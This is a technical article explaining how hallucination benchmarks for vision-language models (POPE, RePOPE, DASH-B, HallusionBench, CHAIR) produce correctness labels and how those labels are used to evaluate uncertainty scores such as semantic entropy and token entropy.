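# Hallucination benchmarks for vision-language models and how their labels are used to test uncertainty scores

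## Hallucination, uncertainty scores and the test that connects them

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use these models to answer questions about photographs, charts and medical scans, and to describe pictures. Their wrong answers read as well as their right ones, and some mention things that are not in the picture, which researchers call hallucination. Benchmarks supply images, questions and reference answers, which researchers use to give each of a model's answers a correctness label, right or wrong. An uncertainty score is a number that a program computes for an answer without using the reference answer, and it should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Researchers use the labels to test the scores, and they call a score reliable if it is high for wrong answers and low for right ones.

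*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented the model LLaVA and a set of 24 images with 60 questions to probe the weaknesses of models like it. One of the images is a photograph of an open refrigerator. According to its detailed description, a box of strawberries stands on the left and three yogurts on the right: a large bottle of non-fat yogurt, a small cup of blueberry yogurt, and another small cup of unknown flavour. When asked whether there was strawberry-flavoured yogurt in the fridge, LLaVA answered yes.

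### From image to text, one token at a time

LLaVA is a useful example because its design is very simple; *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) presents it as a minimal template for models of this type. A vision encoder, a network already trained to match pictures with captions, turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors, Z. A matrix W then converts them, H = W·Z, into vectors of the same length as those the language model uses for words. A language model handles text in units called tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and the converted image vectors are called visual tokens. The language model receives the visual tokens and the tokens of the question as one sequence and continues it.

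To continue the sequence, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it and runs the model again, until a stop marker comes up. So the probability of a whole answer a with L tokens, given the image v and the question q, is a product:

p(a | v, q) = p(a₁ | v, q) × p(a₂ | v, q, a₁) × … × p(a_L | v, q, a₁, …, a_{L−1})

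Suppose the first token of the answer to the fridge question is "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4 (these numbers are invented). About six runs in ten will then begin with "Yes", and the rest of the reply has to continue from that word. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) put this question to twelve models and print a wrong reply from one of them. The reply begins with yes, then gives the packaging and flavour label on a container towards the right as evidence. The yogurts are on the right, but the strawberry label does not exist.

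A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the program uses the model's probabilities as they are. A lower temperature exaggerates the differences between them. At 0.1, the split of 0.6 to 0.4 becomes roughly 0.98 to 0.02, so nearly every run outputs "Yes".

The product above does not separate the image's contribution from that of the language prior, which is the model's expectation from text about what the answer should be, whatever the image shows. For the fridge, Liu and colleagues suspect a failure of seeing. The photograph contains yogurt and strawberries, and LLaVA seems at times to treat an image as a "bag of patches" whose parts it cannot put together correctly. The wrong "yes" would look the same if it came from the language prior.

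### Hallucination and other errors

Researchers define hallucination differently. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, include any conflict with the image or with established world knowledge. Calling apples peaches conflicts with the image, while mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids conflicts with knowledge about landmarks and is classed separately in the survey, under factuality. Conflicts with the image can concern an object, a property of an object (such as a clock's colour or shape), or the scene as a whole (such as whether something is on the left or the right). The fridge answer gets a property wrong, because the yogurt cups are there but the flavour is false.

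When testing uncertainty scores, it helps to define hallucination narrowly, as content in an answer that the image does not support. Many errors fall outside this definition. A description of a fridge that leaves out the milk may be poor, but it invents nothing. A model can also read the poles of two magnets correctly and still conclude that they attract when they repel, which is a reasoning mistake. Refusals can count as errors too. In the comparison by Seifi and colleagues, one model was asked to introduce a historical figure in a picture and replied that it would need more context. The reply was marked wrong because the reference answer was a short biography of Cai Lun, the Chinese court official traditionally credited with inventing paper, but it contained no false statement about the image.

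In the fridge example, a reply like "I can't tell, one of the cups has no readable label" is arguably the most careful answer, but it would probably count as an error against a reference answer of "no". Seifi and colleagues therefore use the term "error detection" when answers are a sentence or longer, and reserve "hallucination" for ungrounded content. For multiple-choice and short answers, they treat errors and hallucinations as the same thing. Many benchmarks with "hallucination" in their name provide labels for errors instead.

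### Scores from token probabilities

The cheapest scores use the probabilities that the model produces anyway. Token entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the vocabulary at one position:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over all tokens v

H is 0.67 (using natural logarithms) for the invented split of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.06 for a split of 0.99 and 0.01. An answer has an entropy at each token position, and these are usually reduced to one number by taking the mean or the maximum. The mean describes the answer as a whole, while the maximum depends only on the token with the highest entropy. In a reply about yogurt, that token might be the "Yes" at the start or a harmless choice of adjective.

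Entropy also depends on temperature. At temperature 0.1, the entropy of the 0.6/0.4 split drops from 0.67 to about 0.09, so a doubtful answer looks almost certain. Seifi and colleagues generate the answer at temperature 0.1, then run a second generation at temperature 1 solely to measure the entropy.

Sequence probability uses the product from above. A less probable answer gets a higher uncertainty score, which is either −p(a | v, q) or −log p(a | v, q). Longer answers therefore tend to get higher scores. Two tokens at probability 0.9 each give an answer probability of 0.81, while twenty such tokens give 0.12, even though each token is just as probable. The usual fix is to average the log-probabilities over the tokens instead of adding them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this fix in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* and acknowledge that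 it has had some success in practice but has little theory behind it.

Averaging does not correct for differences in wording. When asked for the capital of France, a model may spread its probability over "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". The token scores then rise, even though there is no uncertainty about the city.

### Scores from the meaning of repeated answers

Semantic entropy is an attempt to measure the doubt about the city and ignore the doubt about the phrasing. Farquhar and colleagues ask the same question several times, ten in their main experiments, at temperature 1. They then sort the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question, and a second language model decides whether that holds. The probabilities of the answers in a group add up to the probability of the group, p(C), after rescaling so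 that all groups sum to one. The score is the entropy over groups:

SE = −Σ p(C) log p(C), summed over the groups C

If a company does not disclose token probabilities, the share of answers in each group can replace p(C). Suppose ten runs on the fridge question give six answers that mean yes and four that mean no. Then SE = −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.67. If all ten answers mean no, SE is zero, even if each is worded differently. The score applies to the question more than to any one answer, so it is 0.67 here whether the recorded answer is yes or no.

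The uncertainty score depends on sorting the answers correctly, and the sorting can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues report a case where a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The method put these in different groups and flagged a right answer as doubtful. It would also separate "Yes" from "Yes, in the cup on the right", because the longer answer entails the shorter one but not the reverse. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested entailment models on pairs of correct answers of very different length, such as "It is Paris." and a longer sentence giving the same answer. The average similarity was 0.29, on a scale where matching answers should score near 1. General-purpose sentence encoders, which some methods use instead, made the opposite mistake and gave 0.91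 to pairs that contradicted each other on the fact in question.

Kernel language entropy softens the sorting. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, drop the hard groups and build a matrix K that holds a degree of similarity for every pair of answers, scaled so that its diagonal sums to one. The score is the von Neumann entropy of the matrix, a quantity from quantum physics that amounts to ordinary entropy over the eigenvalues λ of K:

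KLE = −Tr(K log K) = −Σ λ log λ

For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 0.69 when s = 0, 0.56 when s = 0.5 and zero when s = 1. Semantic entropy, with two equally probable answers, can only be 0.69 or zero.

To get the similarities, Nikitin and colleagues treat the answers as points in a network, with links whose strength depends on which answers entail which. They then compute a heat kernel, K = e^(−tL), where L is a matrix that encodes the links and t sets how far similarity spreads along them. Finally, they rescale K so that its diagonal sums to one. Two answers now count as a partial match if only one entails the other. Semantic entropy is a special case in which answers are alike within a group and unrelated across groups.

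### Scores from asking the model

A third approach is to ask the model whether its own answer is reliable. For P(true), the researcher shows the model the question and its answer, then asks whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score depends on the probability of each option, not on which option the model prints. If the various ways of writing "A" or "True" have a total probability of 0.63 and those for "B" or "False" 0.07, then P(true) = 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.07) = 0.9, and the uncertainty score is 1 − P(true) = 0.1. The procedure varies between papers. Farquhar and colleagues also include in the prompt the other answers that the model sampled and up to 20 worked examples with the correct verdicts, so their version requires some labels, while Seifi and colleagues use no labelled examples.

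Stated confidence is an even simpler uncertainty score. The prompt asks for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100%, and lower confidence gives a higher score. A related prompt tells the model to return "unknown" if it cannot answer confidently, which gives a score with two values. Both methods need only the model's text, so they work when its probabilities are unavailable. However, the model must follow the requested format. In Seifi and colleagues' experiments, a reply without a readable number gets the maximum uncertainty, regardless of the answer.

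Other scores, unlike these, alter the image and compare the answers. VL-Uncertainty blurs the image in steps, rewords the question, and measures how much the answers vary in meaning. VASE contrasts answers about the original image with answers about a noisy copy to separate the image's contribution from the language prior. VAUQ scores how much the image reduces the model's uncertainty. If the model still answers "yes" to the fridge question when the fridge is too blurred to make out, its original answer probably didn't depend on the yogurt cups.

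### The test in five steps

Nearly all experiments that test uncertainty scores against hallucination labels follow the same outline. The steps below apply Seifi and colleagues' version to the fridge question.

1. Pose a question. It comes from a benchmark, with an image and a reference answer, which here is that there is no strawberry-flavoured yogurt. The question has had a long life: *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) includes it in a benchmark of its own, where one model got 15 of the 60 questions from this source right and another 31.
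2. Record an answer. The model generates one at temperature 0.1, and this is the answer that the label will be about. The model in the printed example said yes and cited the label on the cup.
3. Label it. A correctness function, meaning any procedure that turns an answer and a reference into a label, decides between right and wrong. Here it is a judge model, GPT-4o, which receives the question, the reference and the answer as text and says whether the two match in meaning. They do not, so the label is "wrong".
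4. Compute the score, without the reference. Ten further answers at temperature 1 gave a semantic entropy of 1.79, about what an even spread over six meanings would produce. Kernel language entropy was 2.05, on a scale that runs, with these settings, from 0.15 when all ten answers agree to 2.30 when none are related. The first value was higher than for 73% of the answers in the benchmark and the second higher than for 78%. The largest token entropy stayed below the 55th percentile, and the model did not say "unknown" when the prompt allowed it.
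5. Measure how well the score separates wrong from right over the whole benchmark. The usual statistic, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with 0.5 as chance. On these 60 questions the models were right 56.6% of the time on average, which makes about 34 right answers per model. The fridge answer therefore enters some 34 comparisons, and it helps the score in each one that it wins.

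Everything up to the fourth step concerns one answer, which is not enough to show that a score works. The semantic scores did well on the fridge example and token entropy did not, but Seifi and colleagues chose that example to illustrate this difference. They also print examples where the semantic scores fail.

### Why correctness stands in for uncertainty

No ground-truth labels for uncertainty exist, as Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Benchmarks therefore measure how well an uncertainty score distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. When a model answers whether an image shows yogurt, for example, annotators can check the image for yogurt but cannot look up how uncertain the model was.

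The substitution can make a good uncertainty score look worse even when every label is right, because a model can guess correctly. Suppose a model is certain and correct on half of a set of yes/no questions and guesses at random on the other half. A perfect uncertainty score would be 0 on the first half and 1 on the second. But half of the guesses are right, so a third of all the right answers have a score of 1. The AUROC of this perfect score is therefore 0.83, counting ties as half.

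A model can also be consistently wrong. If it has learned a common misconception, it gives the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another random draw might have given a different one. The correctness labels in their tests cover both kinds of mistake, so they regard their results as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations. If the model in the fridge example had said yes in all ten extra runs, its semantic entropy would have been zero. That score would have correctly shown that the runs agreed, but the test would have counted it as a failure of the score because the answer was wrong.

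## Yes-or-no questions labelled from image annotations

A judge model labelled the fridge answer by comparing two pieces of text. Labelling is much easier for a closed question, which has a fixed set of answers. If people have already listed the objects in a photograph, a program can generate a yes-or-no question about an object, look up the correct answer in the list and compare it with the vision-language model's answer.

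Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known benchmark of this kind, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. The usual method at the time was to count false objects in a model's captions, but they found this count unstable. For one model, it doubled when the prompt asked for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption".

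### How POPE produces a label

The photographs come from COCO, a dataset whose annotators marked the objects in each picture from a list of 80 classes, such as person, chair and broccoli.

1. They picked 500 photographs at random, each with more than three marked objects.
2. For each photograph, they put three of the marked objects into a template, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The reference answer is "yes".
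3. They put three classes that the annotators had not marked in that photograph into the same template. The reference answer is "no".
4. When a model replies, a program searches the reply for "yes" or "no" and compares the word with the reference answer. If they match, the label is "right".

The benchmark has three versions, which differ in how they choose objects for the "no" questions. The random version draws from all the classes not marked in the picture. The popular version takes the unmarked classes that are most frequent in the whole dataset. The adversarial version takes the unmarked classes that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture, such as skis for a snowboarding scene or a refrigerator for a kitchen. Li and colleagues chose these rules after studying captions from four models, in which about half of the invented objects were among the ten most frequent in COCO.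 Each version has 3,000 questions, including the same 1,500 "yes" questions.

The reference answers exist before any model sees the questions, and the same 9,000 answers work for every model, so testing a new one takes only computing time. A test of uncertainty scores can therefore get thousands of correctness labels without a person or a judge model reading the replies. The method also extends easily to other images. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses a 27,000-question version that adds images from two other datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA. *Before the Token Commits* (2026) takes 8,000 true and false statements from COCO and GQA annotations, including statements about counts, attributes and relations.

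The matching step can also go wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes reply without using "yes" or "no". In *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), GPT-4o-mini gave valid replies to POPE's questions for only 77.5% of the images. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) distinguishes four ways of reading off the answer and reports that it could not verify which one was used for any of the published results it surveyed.

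Published scores for the same model vary. For LLaVA-1.5 on the popular questions, *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 80.0%, *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) reports 81.9%, and the counts in *CAST* (2026) imply 86.2%. Different image sets, model sizes, decoding settings and readouts could each explain part of the gap.

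### Scores in 2023 and since

POPE's main statistic is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision P is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct. Recall R is the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" that the model answers with "yes". F1 = 2PR / (P + R). A model that says "yes" to everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 66.7%.

On the adversarial questions, three of the five models that Li and colleagues tested in 2023 almost always said "yes" (LLaVA 99.1% of the time, mPLUG-Owl 98.7% and MultiModal-GPT 100%), and their accuracies were between 50% and 51%. InstructBLIP was the most accurate model, at 88.7% on the random questions, 81.4% on the popular ones and 74.4% on the adversarial ones.

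Li and colleagues also tried four wordings of the question on LLaVA. F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%, which they take as evidence that POPE is stable. This evidence is weak, because a model that nearly always says "yes" will score about 66.7% however the question is worded. Augustin and colleagues later tried eleven wordings on PaliGemma, using images chosen to fool it. On one set of these images, its rate of false "yes" answers ranged from 28% for "Is OBJ in the image?" to 88% for "Can a OBJ be seen in the image?", where OBJ stands for the object. PaliGemma's training had included the first of these two wordings.

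Newer models score much higher. In *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reaches 94.1% accuracy on the random questions and 87.8% on the adversarial ones. *To See or To Please* (2026) reports accuracies between 79.5% and 88.5% for nine models, with the top six less than three F1 points apart. When scores are this close, small labelling errors can change the models' ranking.

### What two people found when they checked the labels

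Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked POPE's labels for its 500 photographs. Two people looked at each image and question and agreed that the object was visible, that it was not visible, or that the case was ambiguous. Of POPE's 1,500 "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were for ambiguous cases. The "no" labels were much more accurate, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% for ambiguous cases.

The wrong "yes" labels mostly come from similar or related objects. The COCO annotators marked a scooter as a motorcycle, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, parsley on a plate as broccoli, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. The wrong "no" labels come from objects that are easy to miss, such as people behind glass, chairs hidden behind a tennis player, or a thin stripe of carrot in coleslaw. In the ambiguous cases, the answer depends on what the word means, such as whether a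 teddy bear counts as a bear or an airport vehicle counts as a car, and COCO's annotators labelled these cases inconsistently.

The quality of the "no" labels depends on how POPE selects the absent objects. In the random version, 0.3% of these labels were wrong and 1.3% were ambiguous, compared with 2.6% and 4.4% in the popular version and 2.2% and 7.3% in the adversarial version. A randomly chosen object is almost never in the picture, but a kitchen is quite likely to contain a refrigerator, which an annotator may have overlooked. The questions that are hardest for the model therefore tend to have less reliable "no" labels.

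In a larger study of COCO, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark 5,000 validation images again and ended up with 51,487 objects instead of 36,781. Missing objects were by far the most common error (16,219 cases), while only 254 had the wrong class. A missed object makes a "no" label in POPE wrong only if the original annotators missed every object of that class in the picture. If they marked fourteen of twenty people in a street, the question about a person still gets the right label. Most of the missed objects were also small or uncertain. Only 2,685 remained when Penquitt and colleagues required a height of at least 40 pixels and strong agreement among annotators. Wrong classes may matter more in POPE because it counts each class once per picture, whether the picture contains one object of that class or many.

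Neuhaus and Hein then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. The table shows the scores for six of them, averaged over the three versions.

| Model | Share of "yes" answers on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) |
| Ovis2-8B | 45.5% | 90.0% (2) | 94.1% (3) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) |
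| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7% (4) | 91.1% (12) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) |

Models that answer "yes" less often moved up the ranking under the corrected labels. The original labels counted 254 of InternVL2.5-78B's "no" answers as wrong. The corrected labels counted only about 78 as wrong, because many of the objects in question were absent or ambiguous. The model's recall rose from 83.1% to 93.4%, while its precision hardly changed. InternVL2.5-26B's precision fell from 87.1% to 84.8%, because some of its "yes" answers had matched labels that were wrong. Small changes in score could reorder the original ranking, since only 1.4 points of F1 separated first place from twelfth.

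On the random questions, the number of false "yes" answers roughly doubled for most models. For Ovis2-4B, it rose from 24 to 49. POPE had therefore labelled about half of these mistakes as correct.

### Few mistakes left, and a harder benchmark

Augustin and colleagues checked POPE's labels by examining a model's apparent mistakes. PaliGemma answered "yes" to 137 of the 4,500 questions with the reference answer "no". They found that 35 of the 137 images (25.5%) did contain the object and another 31 (22.6%) were ambiguous, which leaves 71 clear hallucinations.

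Only 1.7% of the "no" labels are wrong, but a quarter of the answers counted as hallucinations were correct, because a good model rarely disagrees with a correct label but disagrees with nearly every wrong one. As models improve, wrong labels account for a growing share of their recorded mistakes. This particularly affects tests of uncertainty scores, because every comparison in the AUROC includes a recorded mistake.

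Augustin and colleagues conclude that POPE is saturated, meaning it has little room left to distinguish good models from better ones. The models they compared answered "no" to about 96% of the questions whose reference answer was "no". The conclusion fits the random questions better than the adversarial ones. In Neuhaus and Hein's results, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO wrongly answered "yes" to 464 of 1,497 adversarial questions, even with corrected labels.

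To find harder images, Augustin and colleagues built a search procedure called DASH (Detection and Assessment of Systematic Hallucinations). For each of 380 objects, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it, and DASH uses these to search a very large collection of web images. A second variant generates an image and adjusts it until the model under test answers "yes" but an object detector does not detect the object, then searches for real photographs that resemble it. DASH keeps photographs for which the model answers "yes" and the detector does not detect the object, and looks for more like them.

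The search found more than 950,000 images in which at least one of three models reported an object that wasn't there. PaliGemma reported ptarmigans, a mountain bird, on empty mountainsides and sausages in pictures of baobab trees. The detector also missed some objects, but in a sample of ten images per object, people found the object in only 5.2%.

DASH-B is a benchmark made from the images that also fooled two stronger models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B. Two people confirmed that the object was absent from each of about 1,300 images, which cover 70 objects. Augustin and colleagues added a similar number of photographs that contain the objects. PaliGemma2-3B correctly answered "no" for 97.3% of the absent objects on POPE but only 40.9% on DASH-B. GPT-4o-mini, the best model in the 2025 comparison, scored about 77% on DASH-B.

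DASH-B has better labels and many more mistakes to study. But its error rates do not show how often models fail on ordinary photographs, because its images were chosen because models failed on them. This selection also rules out comparisons involving Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B, which would by design get every question about an absent object wrong.

Removing an object from a photograph is another way to ensure that the correct answer is "no". *HII-DPO* (2026) describes a benchmark of images with one object masked out, where any "yes" about that object counts as a hallucination. A model that always said "no" would get a perfect score on these questions, but not on DASH-B, which also includes photographs that contain the object.

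### Questions that experts write in pairs

POPE only covers whether an object is present. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has 1,129 yes/no questions, written by experts, about 346 images, including charts, maps, posters, geometric figures and optical illusions. Of these images, 165 are originals and 181 are versions the experts edited, for example by flipping the picture, changing a number or recolouring an object. The edit often reverses the right answer. One map has Delaware and Arizona swapped, so a model that answers from its knowledge of US geography will get the question about the northernmost state wrong.

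About half of the questions, such as whether two orange circles are the same size, make no sense without the image. The others, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, have answers a model might already know. Guan and colleagues also ask 178 of these without an image. GPT-4 compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or unclear. Unclear replies count as wrong, except when there is no image. GPT-4's marking was close to human marking, giving GPT-4V an overall accuracy of 65.3% against 67.6%.

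The pairs allow a stricter score, question-pair accuracy, which counts a question as right only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the image. A model that always says "yes" fails whenever an edit reverses the answer. In the original results, GPT-4V got 31.4% of the pairs right, Claude 3 got 21.8%, and LLaVA-1.5 got 9.5%, below the 15.6% for random answers. GPT-4V correctly answered 79.6% of the questions about unedited material and 38.4% of those about edited images.

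These scores are from 2023 and 2024, but researchers still use the benchmark. Yu and colleagues report that their method for reducing hallucination raises LLaVA-1.5's pair accuracy from 8.1% to 17.1%. That is only about the score that the benchmark's original paper reports for random answers.

Guan and colleagues also use the pairs of original and edited images to diagnose mistakes. If a model answers correctly for the original image but wrongly gives the same answer for the edited one, they attribute the mistake to the model's prior knowledge. If the answer changes but is wrong or unclear, they attribute the mistake to a failure to read the image. The first inference is unreliable, because a model that doesn't notice the edit would also repeat its answer.

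*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) applied the same idea to six classic illusions and five newer models. Four of the models did well on the originals and badly on the modified versions, as one would expect if they recognised the illusion and gave the well-known answer. The fifth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did better on the modified versions (65.9%) than on the originals (42.7%). Average accuracy was 50.9%, about what guessing would give.

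For tests of uncertainty scores, HallusionBench provides a far higher share of wrong answers than POPE and some control over the language prior. However, it has few questions, and they test many different abilities. Failing to tell whether a triangle is regular is a different kind of error from describing a refrigerator that isn't in the image. Answers to the questions without an image cannot be hallucinations if hallucination means content that the image does not support.

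### Questions about scenes with known contents

Computer-generated scenes avoid the problem of overlooked objects because the program that draws each scene has a complete list of its contents. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) uses CLEVR, a dataset of scenes made of simple shapes. The list for each scene gives every object's colour, size, material and shape, and the spatial relations between objects. A second program fills in question templates and works out the answers from this list. The benchmark has 600 such questions, 150 each about attributes, existence, relations and counts.

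The labels were not always correct, even though the scenes were known exactly. When the researchers checked all 600 questions against the scenes, they found problems with 138. In 21 cases, the answer to an existence question contradicted the scene. Another 93 questions referred to an object that was not unique, such as "the red cube" in a scene with two. A further 24 relation questions had more than one correct answer. All the counting questions passed the check, but only 56 of the 150 relation questions did.

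The faults are in the questions and answers, and a program can find them using the scene lists. On COCO, two people had to check 500 photographs to do the same job. But a blue cylinder doesn't make a green sphere more likely, so these scenes are less likely to cause the kind of error where a model sees a snowboard and reports skis next to it. A score that detects errors in counting cubes may therefore not detect when a model reports a refrigerator that isn't there.

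### The tendency to answer "yes"

The models that answered "yes" to almost everything in 2023 may still have been able to distinguish pictures that contained an object from pictures that didn't. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates how well an observer can tell two cases apart from how readily the observer says "yes". If a picture gives a model some amount of evidence for a refrigerator, the model answers "yes" when that evidence exceeds a threshold. With a very low threshold, it will answer "yes" even when the evidence is weak. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) treats hallucination as either a failure to distinguish the cases or a threshold that is too low.

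*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas. H is the share of present objects that get a "yes", FA is the share of absent objects that get a "yes", and z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

The sensitivity d′ is higher when the model better separates present from absent objects. The criterion c is zero when the model favours neither answer, negative when it leans towards "yes" and positive when it leans towards "no".

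*CAST*, which presents a method for reducing hallucination, reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 1,360 of POPE's 1,500 popular questions about present objects and 274 of the 1,500 about absent ones. The hit rate H is therefore 0.907 and the false-alarm rate FA is 0.183, which gives d′ = 2.23 and c = −0.21. With the new method, the model answered "yes" to 1,277 questions about present objects and 120 about absent ones, so d′ = 2.45 and c = 0.18. False "yes" answers fell from 274 to 120, but false "no" answers rose from 140 to 223.

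Most of the drop in false "yes" answers comes from the change in threshold. If d′ had stayed at 2.23 and only c had moved to 0.18, the formulas give about 147 false "yes" answers, compared with the 120 observed. The model did get slightly better at telling the cases apart, but a count of hallucinations alone would make this improvement look much larger.

Guan and colleagues suggest that the models they tested lean towards "yes" because most questions in the models' training data have that answer. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) proposes another cause, which is that the model's later layers give too much attention to the system tokens, which carry general instructions, at the expense of other input. In one example, a model answered "yes" when asked whether strawberries on a pizza were a normal scene, but described the picture in its explanation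 as "not typical". Shifting attention away from the system tokens changed the answer to "no", while the explanation still described the picture as unusual. The model had apparently detected what was odd about the pizza before the change.

The bias towards one answer varies by model and task. *VaPR* (2025) found that LLaVA, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL models favoured "yes" on a benchmark of paired questions, and that further training could make them favour "no". Newer models can also be strongly biased. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Claude Fable 5 identified every generated portrait but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-generated, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered "AI" 86.9% of the time.

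Label errors can also make a model look biased towards one answer. InternVL2.5-78B answered "yes" to 43.7% of POPE's questions. Because half of the reference answers are "yes", this suggests a bias towards "no". After Neuhaus and Hein's corrections, about 43.2% of the reference answers were "yes" and the model answered "yes" to 42.6% of the remaining questions, so the apparent bias almost disappeared.

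A model that leans strongly towards "yes" can be no more accurate than chance, yet its uncertainty score can still have a perfect AUROC. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 whenever the object is present and 0.80 whenever it is absent (invented numbers), and always outputs the more probable word. It always says "yes", so it is right half the time on a balanced set. Its token entropy is 0.20 for every right answer and 0.50 for every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. Semantic entropy is a coarser measure here because ten sampled answers to a yes/no question can split in only six ways that affect the score, from unanimous to five against five. About one absent object in nine would still get ten "yes" answers. If the score uses the shares of the sampled answers, its AUROC on the same model and labels is about 0.84.

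## Image descriptions labelled object by object or claim by claim

When a model describes an image in its own words instead of answering a yes-or-no question, it chooses what to mention, so a benchmark has to find the statements in the description before it can check them. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), an early method that researchers still use, which checks only the words for objects.

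### How CHAIR labels a caption

CHAIR uses the photographs and the 80 object classes of COCO, the dataset behind POPE.

1. A program splits the caption into words and puts each word in the singular.
2. It looks up each word in a list of synonyms that maps words to classes. "Player", for example, becomes "person". The program ignores words that are not on the list, and it treats "hot dog" as one item so that it doesn't count as a dog.
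3. It collects the classes that are in the picture from two sources: the annotators' object labels, and captions that people wrote for the same photograph.
4. A mention of a class found in neither source gets the label "hallucinated". Every other mention gets the label "real".

Both COCO's object annotations and the human-written captions are necessary. COCO's annotators marked dining tables but not coffee tables, while caption writers call either one a table. The captions also mention some objects that the annotators overlooked, but they leave out much of what is visible. When Rohrbach and colleagues used only one source, the measured hallucination rate rose, and they judged most of the extra cases to be labelling errors.

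The labels give two rates, one per object mention (i, for instance) and one per caption (s, for sentence):

CHAIR_i = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIR_s = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

Rohrbach and colleagues give two captions for an image of a woman on the phone. One model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", although there is no bench, and another wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone". The first caption mentions three objects (person, cell phone, bench) and the second mentions two. One of the five object mentions is hallucinated, so CHAIR_i is 1/5, or 20%. One of the two captions contains a hallucinated object, so CHAIR_s is 1/2, or 50%. The caption with the bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption resembles human-written ones, while the correct caption scored 0.54.

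### Errors that CHAIR does not count

CHAIR would miss the strawberry yogurt in the fridge, because its 80 classes include neither yogurt nor strawberries. *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues, 2023) gives another example, in which a model describes a picture of a child playing the drums as a man playing the guitar. CHAIR counts no hallucination, because guitars are not on its list and "man" and "child" both map to "person". It would also miss a goose described as a duck, since both are birds.

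Errors in attributes and relations don't affect the score either. CHAIR_i is still zero if the caption says the woman's red phone is blue, or says she is on the bench when she is standing next to it.

*ALOHa* (2024) suggests how much CHAIR's fixed object list misses. It uses a language model to extract the objects from a caption, then measures their similarity to objects from reference captions and an object detector. It correctly identified 13.6% more hallucinated objects than CHAIR on COCO captions that people had checked for hallucinations, and 30.8% more on nocaps, which includes objects beyond COCO's classes.

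A model can lower both rates by leaving objects out of its descriptions. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that adjusts a model's attention to the image while it writes. Without the method, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a CHAIR_s of 47.9%, and its captions named 78.1% of the objects in the pictures. At the strongest setting, CHAIR_s fell to 1.4%, but the captions named only 8.9% of the objects. Song and colleagues call such low rates artificial and use a milder setting.

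Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, also warn that shorter captions are enough to reduce CHAIR_s, and report both CHAIR_s and the share of objects named. *VIGOR* (2026) reports CHAIR for output lengths of 64 and 512.

### AMBER and OpenCHAIR

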